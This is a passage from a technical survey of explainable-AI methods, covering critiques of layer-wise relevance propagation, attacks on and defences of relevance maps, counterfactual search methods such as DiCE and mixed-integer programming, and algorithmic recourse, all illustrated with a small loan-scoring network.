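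Composites fix only part of the problem. On VGG-16, the basic rule in the fully connected layers preserved the difference between classes, so the map could become stronger in one region and weaker in another, but the details within a region still came from the convolutional layers and stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has one fully connected layer, the composite did not solve the problem. The theorem does not cover the gamma rule, which keeps some negative shares, or the later rules for attention.

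Several explanations for these results have since appeared. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information the network used, not a score for each input. If so, they are useful for some purposes, but a bank could not use them to show why the answer was "refuse" rather than "approve".

### How much a randomisation test can prove

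Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop LRP, replied that researchers had read too much into these tests. Their strongest point is that the tests favor noise. The tests usually measure the similarity of two maps with an index called SSIM, which depends on how the maps vary together. Two maps of pure noise are unrelated, so a method that returned random numbers would get a nearly perfect score on the tests. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage.

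They also argued that a faithful map should not change completely when a network is partly randomised, because the network retains much of its old behaviour. If the lower layers of VGG-16 do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry information around the randomised layer, and the scores before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Their theorem implies that if two equally large groups of neurons differ tenfold in activation, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one.

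Their demonstrations used composites of the gamma and basic rules on VGG-16 and of the alpha-beta and epsilon rules on ResNet-34. They recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects the map, not for ranking methods that pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) supports this caution. Even guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed so that each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label.

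The reply does not refute what Sixt and colleagues found. They compared two classes in a single trained network, with nothing randomised, and nearly identical maps for different classes fail even a yes-or-no check. A developer should avoid using the positive-only rule throughout a deep network and should always compare the map for the chosen answer with the map for an alternative.

### When the order of multiplication changes the explanation

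Implementation invariance requires that two programs that compute the same function get the same explanation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that AttnLRP's rule for products violates this requirement. Its example is y = x1·x2·x3 with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, so the output and the total relevance are 24. The rule splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors.

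| Order of calculation | Splitting the 24 | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1·x2)·x3 | 12 to x3, 12 to the product x1·x2 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x1·(x2·x3) | 12 to x1, 12 to the product x2·x3 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The order of multiplication never changes the output, but it determines whether x1 or x3 appears twice as important. Removal avoids this problem because setting any one input to zero changes the output by 24 in either order.

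To see whether this matters in a trained network, You and colleagues built an attention model for small images of digits without softmax, which lets the queries, keys and values be multiplied in either order. The two versions shared all their weights and gave identical answers, but their AttnLRP maps correlated at only 0.79. In ordinary transformers, softmax sits between the two multiplications and fixes their order, so the result does not apply to them directly. Still, an AttnLRP score for a factor in a product depends partly on how a programmer wrote the formula.

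The paper then used single-token removal as the standard for BERT on two collections of film reviews, SST and IMDB, whose reviews are longer. The table gives each method's correlation with removal scores and the gap between two removal curves, one starting with the least relevant tokens and the other with the most relevant. A larger gap means the method separated important from unimportant tokens more clearly.

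| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Removal of single tokens | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP's relevance scores agree with the effects of removing parts of the input much better than AttnLRP's on SST, and about equally well on IMDB. You et al. attribute the difference to AttnLRP's softmax rule, since CP-LRP sends no relevance through softmax. Switching this rule off layer by layer helped most in the middle and later layers.

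### Whether agreement with removal is the right standard

The last row of the table gives reason to doubt single-token removal, the reference for the correlations. When the researchers removed tokens cumulatively, it produced a smaller gap than both LRP methods, and on IMDB the gap was less than half as large. Redundancy is a likely reason, and longer reviews contain more of it. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "excellent", deleting either word changes little, so both get low removal scores, although deleting both might reverse the prediction. You and colleagues also acknowledge that masking tokens can give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on.

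*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a more useful definition, which requires anyone who calls a method faithful to say which changes to the input they mean. An attribution is faithful with respect to those changes if it predicts their effects within a stated tolerance and training prepared the model for inputs changed in this way.

For the refused applicant, the basic rule is exact for small proportional changes. Cutting the debt by 1% raises the applicant's score by 0.14, which is 1% of the debt's relevance of 14. The effect stays proportional until the cut reaches 25%, when h2 switches off. As an estimate of the effect of removing the whole debt, the relevance score is off by 9. This disagreement is no reason to reject the relevance score if the reader wants to know about modest changes. A reader who wants to know what would happen without the debt should be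 given the removal result instead of the relevance score.

### Methods that disagree

In the interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists said that they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. For the loan network, four reasonable calculations give four different answers:

| What the number measures | Income | Debt | Years in the job |
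|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a small percentage change, scaled up to 100% (basic rule) | 12 | −14 | 1 |
| Effect of setting the feature to zero | 11 | −5 | 1 |
| Average effect over all orders of adding features (Shapley value) | 6.83 | −8.67 | 0.83 |
| Effect of replacing the feature with the average applicant's value | −4 | −4 | −1 |

None of these is a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many apparent failures to choices the user never stated, such as the comparison values, and to using a method for a question it was not designed to answer. Stating which question an explanation answers, as the first column does, removes much of the conflict.

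Unlike the basic rule's numbers, those from the gamma and alpha-beta rules have no plain description, so when two propagation rules disagree, a developer can't resolve the disagreement by saying that each measures something different. This is a reason to prefer the basic rule for small credit models, where noise is less of a problem than in deep image networks. A lender could still compute several explanations and show the applicant the most convenient one. Choosing the method and its settings before looking at any case prevents that.

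### Changing the map without changing the decision

Someone can also alter the input to produce a misleading map. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed the pixels of a dog picture so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The network's output stayed nearly the same, but the relevance map matched that of a cat picture. In another case, the map displayed a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

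Their algorithm searches for an altered picture x′ that minimises

‖map(x′) − target map‖² + γ·‖output(x′) − output(x)‖²

The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output where it was. (This γ is a weighting factor, unrelated to the gamma rule.) On VGG-16, they tested 100 pictures for each of six methods, including LRP with the positive-only rule in all layers except the first. No classification changed, and the attack also worked on three other network designs.

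The cause is the same as in the loan network, where one euro more than a debt of 15,000 euros raises the relevance of income from 3 to 12. An image network has many such kinks, and an attacker can change thousands of pixels to reach the right ones. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the curvature of the surfaces of equal output limits how much a gradient map can change.

Their defence is to round off the kinks while computing the explanation. It replaces ReLU with a smooth curve:

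softplus(z) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz))

A smaller β gives a rounder curve. With β = 1, gradient times input assigns income about 7.3 on either side of the 15,000-euro debt, so the jump disappears. In the paper's experiments, lowering β recovered the original maps for all six methods, with only one forward and one backward pass. However, the smoothed explanation describes a slightly different network from the one that made the decision.

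The threat is greatest when the person who supplies the input benefits from a misleading map, or when a company wants to hide what its model relies on. A loan application with three recorded numbers leaves little room for invisible changes, though a scanned document or a photograph does. (Counterfactuals are open to manipulation as well.)

### Whether the impossibility theorems apply to LRP

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some popular attribution methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of comparison inputs. When a model's output is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution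 it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and integrated gradients have both properties.

The proof constructs counterexamples. Take any attribution for a feature, say +5 for income, and any behaviour of the model near the applicant, such as a score that rises with income or one that falls. If the class of models is rich enough, it contains a model with that attribution and that behaviour, because the model can compensate somewhere far from the applicant. Someone who sees only the +5 cannot tell a rising score from a falling one. Formally, for any way of drawing a conclusion from the attribution,

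specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

These are the guaranteed rates of correctly rejecting and correctly detecting a behaviour, and tossing a coin also achieves equality.

The theorem does not cover all of LRP. It applies to attribution methods that use only the model's function, the comparison inputs and the case to explain. Most LRP rules also depend on how the network is built, as the product example shows. Biases and ε also absorb relevance, so the features' relevances usually do not satisfy completeness.

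In ReLU networks without biases, the basic rule is both complete and linear, with zero as the comparison input. But the theorem does not cover such networks, because their outputs cannot vary freely away from the applicant's input. Dividing a feature's relevance by its value also gives the gradient, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient answers questions about sufficiently small changes.

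Relevance scores don't reliably show the effect of larger changes. A plain scorecard with the formula 4·income − 7·debt + years gives the refused applicant the same score of −1 and the same relevances of 12, −14 and 1 as the loan network. The explanation is therefore identical for both models, but clearing the debt would raise the scorecard's score to 13 and the network's only to 4.

The paper's experiments tested the gradient but not LRP. On five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, the gradient sometimes predicted much better than chance whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all experiments, as was every method on images. These results give some support for using the basic rule on a small credit model, but they don't support reading a single pixel's relevance as a prediction.

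To find out what a change would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. In one of their examples, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect with more than 90% reliability whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels. Testing a single loan feature takes far fewer. Running the network at debts of 0, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 euros gives scores of 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5 and −1. The score drops sharply above 15,000 euros, which a relevance of −14 does not show.

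## Finding a counterfactual: the smallest change that alters the decision

The refused applicant would have got the loan with a debt of 15,000 euros instead of 20,000. This is a counterfactual, a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different decision, but a smaller change would have been enough. Most methods look for the counterfactual closest to the original input.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions this way. Their explanations give the values some features had, the values they would have needed, and the score that would have resulted with everything else unchanged. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000. Like a relevance score, such a statement describes the model rather than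 the world.

### Turning the question into a search

Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input x′ to minimise

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input x′, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between x′ and the original input x. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises large changes. λ sets the weight of the first term. The algorithm finds the best x′ for one λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

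Suppose that only the income of the refused applicant may change, by t units of 10,000 euros. The score is then −1 + 4t, the target is 0, and the search minimises λ·(4t − 1)² + t. Setting the slope to zero gives

t = 0.25 − 1/(32λ)

The search returns an income of 32,188 euros with λ = 1, 32,469 euros with λ = 10 and 32,497 euros with λ = 100. The lender would refuse all three, because the distance term always stops the search slightly short of the 32,500 euros that bring the score to 0. Whoever runs the search should therefore aim a little above the threshold and run the model on the result to check that the decision changes, in which case the counterfactual is valid.

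In a larger network, the search can also get stuck at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

### The distance measure decides which change is smallest

Income, debt and years in the job have different units, so a distance needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by its typical spread among the people in the data:

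d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their median. For five people who earn 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 200,000 euros, the median is 40,000 and the MAD is 10,000. The standard deviation is about 67,000, mostly because of the one very high income.

Near the refused applicant, both neurons are active and the score is 4·x1 − 7·x2 + x3, where x1 is income, x2 is debt and x3 is years in the job. The score has to rise by 1. If the typical spreads are 1, 0.5 and 3, the three simplest counterfactuals cost:

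| Change | Amount needed | Without scaling | Divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| More income | 2,500 euros | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Less debt | about 1,430 euros | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Longer in the job | 1 year | 1 | 0.33 |

Scaling makes income the nearest change instead of debt. The unscaled ranking depends on the choice of units. If the lender recorded debt in thousands of euros, the unscaled distance for debt would be 1.43, and income would be the nearest change. The scaled distance would stay the same, because the spread of debt values would grow by the same factor.

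Adding up absolute changes tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the explanation short. If the distance were the sum of the squared scaled changes instead, the nearest counterfactual for this applicant would be about 1,070 euros more income, 470 euros less debt and three more months in the job. Each change is smaller, but the explanation is harder to communicate.

Wachter and colleagues showed the effect on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, the counterfactual for one student lowered the grade average from 3.7 to −1.6. The search tended to change grades because their range is much smaller than that of exam scores. With the MAD distance, the exam scores changed and the grade averages did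 not.

The search also treated race as a number that could take values such as 0.3 or −0.4, although the data recorded it only as 0 or 1. The researchers solved this by running the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and keeping the result closer to the original data.

A feature that already counts in someone's favour can still be the best one to improve. Here, raising income is the smallest change that reverses the refusal, even though income already has a positive relevance of 12 under LRP's basic rule. That relevance is the slope of 4 times the applicant's income, whereas the distance to the counterfactual is the missing score divided by the product of the slope and the spread, 1/(4 × 1) = 0.25.

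Spread is only a rough guide to closeness, since a feature that varies widely among applicants may be hard for any one of them to change. Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, suggests diffusion distance instead, which also accounts for how well real cases connect the two points. No distance in the data is enough on its own to determine which changes are feasible for a person.

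### Several counterfactuals at once

An applicant who can't raise their income gets little from the nearest counterfactual but may be able to pay off some debt. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore searches for k counterfactuals c_1 to c_k together. It minimises

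average loss(c_i) + λ1 × average dist(c_i, x) − λ2 × det(K)

The last term rewards variety. K is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries

K_ij = 1 / (1 + dist(c_i, c_j))

Its determinant, det(K), is 0 if two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they all move far apart. For two counterfactuals, it is 1 minus the square of their similarity. Incomes of 32,500 and 32,600 euros are 0.01 apart in scaled units, which gives a determinant of 0.02. The income and debt counterfactuals from the table are 0.54 apart, which gives 0.58, so DiCE would score the second pair higher. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses the same determinant, as a penalty of 1 − det(K).

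The loss also differs from the 2017 version. A search that aims for a probability of exactly 1 keeps changing the input after the decision has switched, so the changes are larger than necessary. When the wanted decision is approval, DiCE uses max(0, 1 − score), which falls to zero once the score reaches 1. This still takes the search somewhat past the point where the decision switches. For the loan network, a single counterfactual with the default weights λ1 = 0.5 and λ2 = 1 would be an income of 35,000 euros, a raise twice as large as necessary. After the search, DiCE undoes small changes to numerical features as long as the decision stays changed.

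For categorical features such as occupation, DiCE counts any change as a distance of 1. Mothilal and colleagues considered basing the distance on how common each category is, but that is a poor measure of how hard the change is to make, because a new degree is hard to get however many people have one. Users can set a feature's weight, limit its range or exclude it from the search.

The team tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets on income, credit, loans and bail. It generated up to ten counterfactuals per case, and nearly all were valid and distinct. On the bail data, no comparison method for neural networks found more than six for any case. Because DiCE also optimises for variety, its counterfactuals were further from the original than those of methods that only minimised distance. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that DiCE's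 average validity was 96% to 100% on three datasets about income and credit but as low as 68% on hospital triage data.

### Proving that nothing closer exists

A search that follows gradients cannot prove that it has found the nearest counterfactual. For ReLU networks, an exact method can, because the network is a simple linear formula once it is known which neurons are active. The loan network has two neurons and therefore four combinations to check:

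| h1 | h2 | Nearest approved case | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Income of 32,500 euros | 0.25 |
| Active | Inactive | Debt of 15,000 euros, or income of 40,000 euros | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | None | – |
| Inactive | Inactive | No income, no debt, no time in the job | 7.33 |

The first row is the nearest counterfactual overall. The last row shows a fault in the model, which would approve someone with no income because the score is exactly 0.

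Larger networks have far too many combinations to list. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, use mixed-integer programming, a technique for optimising over ordinary numbers and yes-or-no choices together. Each neuron gets a variable δ that is 1 if it is active and 0 if not. For a neuron with output h, whose weighted sum z lies between the bounds l and u, the constraints are

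h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·δ, h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

With δ = 1 the constraints force h to equal z, and with δ = 0 they force h to be 0, as ReLU does. The solver then minimises the distance subject to these constraints and a score of at least 0.

Tight bounds spare the solver most of the computation. Within a scaled distance of 0.25 from the refused applicant, the sum for h2 must lie between 0.75 and 1.25, so h2 must be active and the solver can skip every combination in which it is inactive. One version of the method therefore starts with a very small distance and doubles it until it finds a counterfactual.

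Mohammadi and colleagues compared this approach with DiCE on three datasets, using networks with two layers of ten neurons. The approach found closer counterfactuals in much less time. It also found one for every case, while DiCE failed on 2 of 500 in one dataset. The advantage shrinks as networks grow, because the solver's running time rises faster than DiCE's and rounding errors can make the solver miss counterfactuals. The method suits credit models with a few dozen neurons, but not large image or language models.

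### One point or a whole region

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses exact reasoning to provide a different guarantee. Its explanations list the features to change, the features to keep fixed, and the features that can take any value without affecting the new decision. In the loan network, an applicant with an income of 40,000 euros and unchanged debt gets the loan regardless of how long they have been in the job. An income of 32,500 euros does not guarantee the loan, because the score would fall below 0 again if the applicant had been in the job for less than one year.

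One study compared its method with three others on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using ensembles of decision trees and small neural networks. Growing Spheres draws random points in widening rings around a case until one changes the decision.

| Method | Valid, trees | Features changed, trees | Valid, networks | Features changed, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 92.2% | 20.6 | 89.4% | 20.1 |
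| DiCE | 99.97% | 2.3 | 100% | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 3.5 | 98.3% | 9.8 |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.1 |

The averages of about 20 changed features are surprisingly high, because the search uses a distance meant to keep explanations short. Ignatiev and colleagues ran it with software that required a probability of 1, so it looked for points well past the decision boundary. They also caution that the 2017 method minimises total distance, not the number of changes, so the table is not a general ranking. Their own method guarantees that no smaller part of the listed changes would be enough to alter the decision. A different, shorter list can still exist, and DiCE changed fewer features in about 13% of the cases with trees and 20% of those with networks.

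The guarantee was also narrower for neural networks. On average, 58% of the features could take any value in the explanations for trees, but only 17% in those for networks, or 22% after an extra optimisation step.

### Searching with queries alone

The 2017 search and DiCE's original version use gradients, and exact methods need the model's weights. An outsider who can only submit inputs and read the decisions can still find counterfactuals. Growing Spheres needs only this access, as does the TrustyAI toolkit of Geada and colleagues. TrustyAI uses a constraint solver to propose changed inputs and runs the decision service on them. The service can combine several models and hand-written rules, since the solver only needs its output.

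For a single feature, repeatedly halving the range is enough to find the smallest change that alters the decision. The lender refuses the applicant at an income of 30,000 euros and approves at 40,000. A query at 35,000 is also approved, so the boundary lies between 30,000 and 35,000, and the next query is 32,500. Ten queries narrow the range from 10,000 euros to about 10. This method assumes that the decision switches only once in the range. A few extra queries can make that assumption more credible but cannot prove it. The applicant could not do this with a bank that accepts one application at a time, but an auditor with query access could.

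### What a counterfactual reveals about the model

A valid counterfactual and the original case lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so several counterfactuals can roughly show where the boundary lies around a person. To measure how well they do this, Mothilal and colleagues replaced the human reader with a simple classifier that gives any new case the decision of the most similar example it has been given. With at most ten counterfactuals and the original case, it predicted the model's nearby decisions about as well as LIME, a method that fits a simple model to 5,000 sampled points. This is encouraging, but people may not generalise from examples as the classifier does.

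Counterfactuals can also give auditors evidence of discrimination. In the law-school example, every counterfactual for a Black student changed the student's race to white as well as changing the exam score, which showed that the network's predictions for Black students depended on race. In the bail data, one of DiCE's counterfactuals changed only the defendant's race, to Caucasian.

A counterfactual that leaves out a protected attribute is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant, as Wachter and colleagues state explicitly. None of the counterfactuals for white students changed their race, although the same network used race for everyone. Similarly, the loan network's nearest counterfactual changes only income, yet the score also depends on debt and years in the job. A lender whose model used nationality could give thousands of applicants true counterfactuals about income without ever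 mentioning nationality. An auditor should therefore change the protected attribute directly and compare results across many people. Wachter and colleagues also consider large-scale statistical analysis the better tool for finding systematic bias.

A person shown one counterfactual also can't tell how many others there were. Ignatiev and colleagues counted all the counterfactuals that changed the fewest possible features in their tree models, grouping values that made no difference to the model. The median was 19 per decision and the maximum was 17,697. In 428 of the 3,755 cases, the count did not finish within five minutes. The loan network has at least three counterfactuals that each change only one feature, and the lender decides which one to show the applicant. As with attribution methods, the lender should choose the distance measure before looking at any case.

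A single counterfactual also doesn't describe how the model treats people whose circumstances are less like the applicant's. The loan network and the plain scorecard have the same relevance scores for this applicant and the same nearest counterfactual, an income of 32,500 euros, but they differ widely for someone without debt.

### Why the same search produces noise in images

For image classifiers, the 2017 search usually finds a picture that looks identical to the original but gets a different label. Researchers call this an adversarial example and study it as a security problem. It happens because images have so many features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. If the score has a slope of 0.01 with respect to each feature, changing every feature by 0.001 in the right direction shifts the score by about 1.5, and nobody would see the difference. The change is small by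 any ordinary distance measure, but it doesn't help a person understand the decision.

Some researchers have concluded that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for the two are equivalent. Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that they differ in their relation to the true label and in how strictly they require closeness. An adversarial example is supposed to fool the model, whereas an applicant with 32,500 euros may really deserve the loan. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept the formal equivalence but argue that the two differ in meaning, because people can understand a change such as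 "more income" but not a pattern of faint noise. The search for an explanation therefore has to be restricted to changes that mean something to the reader.

One way to find a counterfactual for a picture is to edit whole regions of it. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) describes an earlier method that replaces parts of the picture with parts of a picture from the other class, which requires suitable pictures of that class. The paper's own method uses only the picture being explained.

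The more common approach is to add a generative model, which has learned what realistic pictures look like. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), early methods used generative adversarial networks, which are often unstable to train, and variational autoencoders, which tend to produce blurry pictures. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step, have become the standard. To make a counterfactual, the software adds noise to the original picture and then removes it step by step. At each step, the classifier's gradient pushes the picture towards the wanted label, while the diffusion model pulls it back towards realistic pictures. Faint noise patterns rarely survive this process, so the label has to change through something visible.

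DiME, the first method of this kind, is slow because the classifier needs clean images, and DiME must run a series of denoising steps to get one from each noisy intermediate stage (*FiRe*, 2026). ACE starts with an adversarial search and uses a diffusion model to turn the result into a more meaningful change. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the edits to the regions that matter for the decision and reports a speed more than 30 times that of its baseline.

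In medicine, such pictures can help locate tumours. Domnich's thesis describes a method that alters an abnormal scan until the classifier labels it normal. Subtracting the new scan from the old one shows where the tumour probably is. On kidney scans, the method located tumours better than attribution methods did, without requiring radiologists to outline tumours by hand for training.

A realistic picture can still mislead, because the generative model may change several features that usually occur together even when the classifier responds to only one of them. Undoing the changes one at a time and rerunning the classifier would show which of them mattered.

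### Counterfactuals for text, and those that language models give for themselves

For text, a common method swaps keywords, such as "terrible" for "great" in a film review, and reruns the model after each swap. Another uses a separate language model to write candidate edits. It is easy to define a distance between two texts but hard to prove that an edit is the smallest possible, because the number of possible texts is unlimited.

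Instead of searching for a counterfactual, one can ask the language model that made the decision what would have changed it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the answers are correct. The researchers gave seven language models simple prediction tasks with two to four features, such as whether a person of a certain age and education earns more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could ask for a prediction on every one and find the nearest counterfactual exactly. They then asked each model for a counterfactual and tested it in a new conversation.

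When the request did not mention size, the proposed changes were nearly always valid but far too large. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave valid answers in 100% of cases on all three tasks, but its changes were larger than necessary by 16%, 42% and 50% of the full range of the data. To move a house above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Such an answer is true but useless, like telling the refused applicant that a millionaire would have got the loan. Averaged over all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the answers were the nearest counterfactual.

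When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to propose changes that were too small instead of too large. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%, so most of the proposed changes would not have altered the prediction. The share of answers that were exactly right rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly, with o3 correct in all 1,000 trials. The predictions were also stable. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every version. In 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, they found that the model never tried to predict its own answers. Instructing it to do so raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

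The seven models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But among those tested, the more capable models were not clearly better at this task, and real applications have many more features. A lender should treat a language model's counterfactual as a suggestion and test it in a new conversation before giving it to an applicant. If the suggested change works but is larger than necessary, the lender can look for a smaller one by querying the model at points between the original application and the suggested version.

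## Turning a counterfactual into advice a person can act on

The nearest counterfactual for the refused applicant is an income of 32,500 euros instead of 30,000. This holds for the current model if the applicant's debt and time in the job stay the same. Using it as advice is riskier, because the raise may come with a new job, which would reset that time to zero, and the lender may retrain the model before the applicant returns. Research on recourse, meaning actions by which a person can obtain a better decision, tries to address such problems before anyone acts on the advice.

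### Which features a person can change

The first check is whether the person can make the change at all. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, build this into the search:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is the change and A(x) is the set of changes open to a person with features x. In the tests, age could not change. Someone can gain a PhD but not lose one, and the number of credit cards has to be a whole number. For linear models, a solver found the easiest permitted change in under 0.1 seconds or proved that none existed. An ordinary search can't prove this, because it may miss a change that exists.

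Such a proof matters because a model can leave some people with no way to obtain approval. Ustun and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, using penalties of different strengths to push weights towards zero. Stronger penalties hardly affected accuracy, but they removed features that people could change, so fewer people had recourse. For those who still had it, the median effort rose from 0.20 to 0.39, which means moving at least one feature by 39 percentiles of the population. The obstacle for people without recourse was a feature that recorded whether they had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. Replacing it with a record of recent defaults would give them a way to obtain approval.

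A permitted change can still be bad advice. In the same paper, one list of changes for a 28-year-old, from another model, included raising the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1. Domnich proposes a criterion called directional coherence, which favours counterfactuals whose features move in the direction one would expect to help. That would keep such advice out of an applicant's letter, but it would also hide that the model treats a late payment as an advantage, which the developer needs to know.

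### Realistic cases and faithful explanations

A counterfactual can also describe a very unusual person. The loan network approves an applicant with no income, no debt and no time in the job, but lenders have few customers like that. The next check is therefore plausibility, which is how closely the counterfactual resembles cases in real data.

*FACE* (2019), a well-known method for this, links training cases that are close to each other. Its counterfactual is a real approved case at the end of a chain of such links. The user can rule out some links, and a shortest-path algorithm then finds the shortest remaining route, as *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) explains. Links through regions with little data count as longer. In practice, the software often estimates this length from the density of the data halfway along the link, according to *Actionable Counterfactual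 Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025).

Suppose the lender's files contain the refused applicant and only three other people, with the following features:

| Income, debt, years in job | Score |
|---|---|
| 3.2, 2, 1 | −0.2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 5 |

The nearest approved case has the same income and half the debt, so FACE's advice would be to pay off 10,000 euros, although paying off about 1,430 would be enough for the model to approve the applicant. If the lender allowed only links shorter than 10,000 euros, there would be no path, and so no advice. The gaps between cases shrink with more data, but people who are unusual in the data will still have fewer paths.

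In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in a comparison of 27 methods. On credit data with a small neural network, FACE's counterfactuals were closer to real cases than those of the 2017 search by Wachter and colleagues (0.15 against 0.21), but almost three times as far from the applicant (0.47 against 0.17). On the COMPAS data, the two methods' counterfactuals were nearly the same distance from the person. The samples were small (at most 50 people each), and neither method succeeded for everyone.

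Altmeyer (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, objects to plausibility as the main goal. A search that returns only realistic cases can make an untrustworthy model look reasonable, because the realism comes from the search and not from the model. In the loan network, such a search would never show that the network approves someone with no income. Altmeyer instead proposes making counterfactuals as faithful to the model as possible, then using them during training so that the model learns to produce plausible ones. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) develops this second step and also accounts for which features people can change.

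Someone who only advises applicants can't retrain the model. It is practical to run two counterfactual searches, an unrestricted one for the developer and one limited to realistic, permitted changes for the applicant.

### What else changes when a person acts

Suppose the applicant follows the advice by moving to a job that pays 32,500 euros. The years in the job fall to 0:

h1 = ReLU(3.25 − 2 + 0) = 1.25

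h2 = ReLU(−3.25 + 4) = 0.75

score = 1.25 − 3·0.75 = −1

The score has not changed. The new job would have to pay 35,000 euros, or the applicant would have to stay in it for a year before reapplying.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, mention a better-paid job as an action that changes income and length of employment together. They argue that advice should consist of actions and their consequences, which requires a causal model, a set of equations for how features affect one another. A feature that nobody changes directly then takes the value

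new value = old value + (prediction from its new causes − prediction from its old causes)

Side effects can also help. In one of their examples, a bank approves loans when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank and saves 30% of any salary. An ordinary counterfactual requires a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But a salary of $85,000 would be enough, because saving 30% of the extra $10,000 would raise savings to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

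Advice that ignored such effects required more effort than advice that accounted for them. Among 50 people whom a model had rated as risky in a German credit dataset, the average difference was 39% with logistic regression and 65% with a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the advice was to wait until he was 38, while the causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow 1,138 instead of 1,938.

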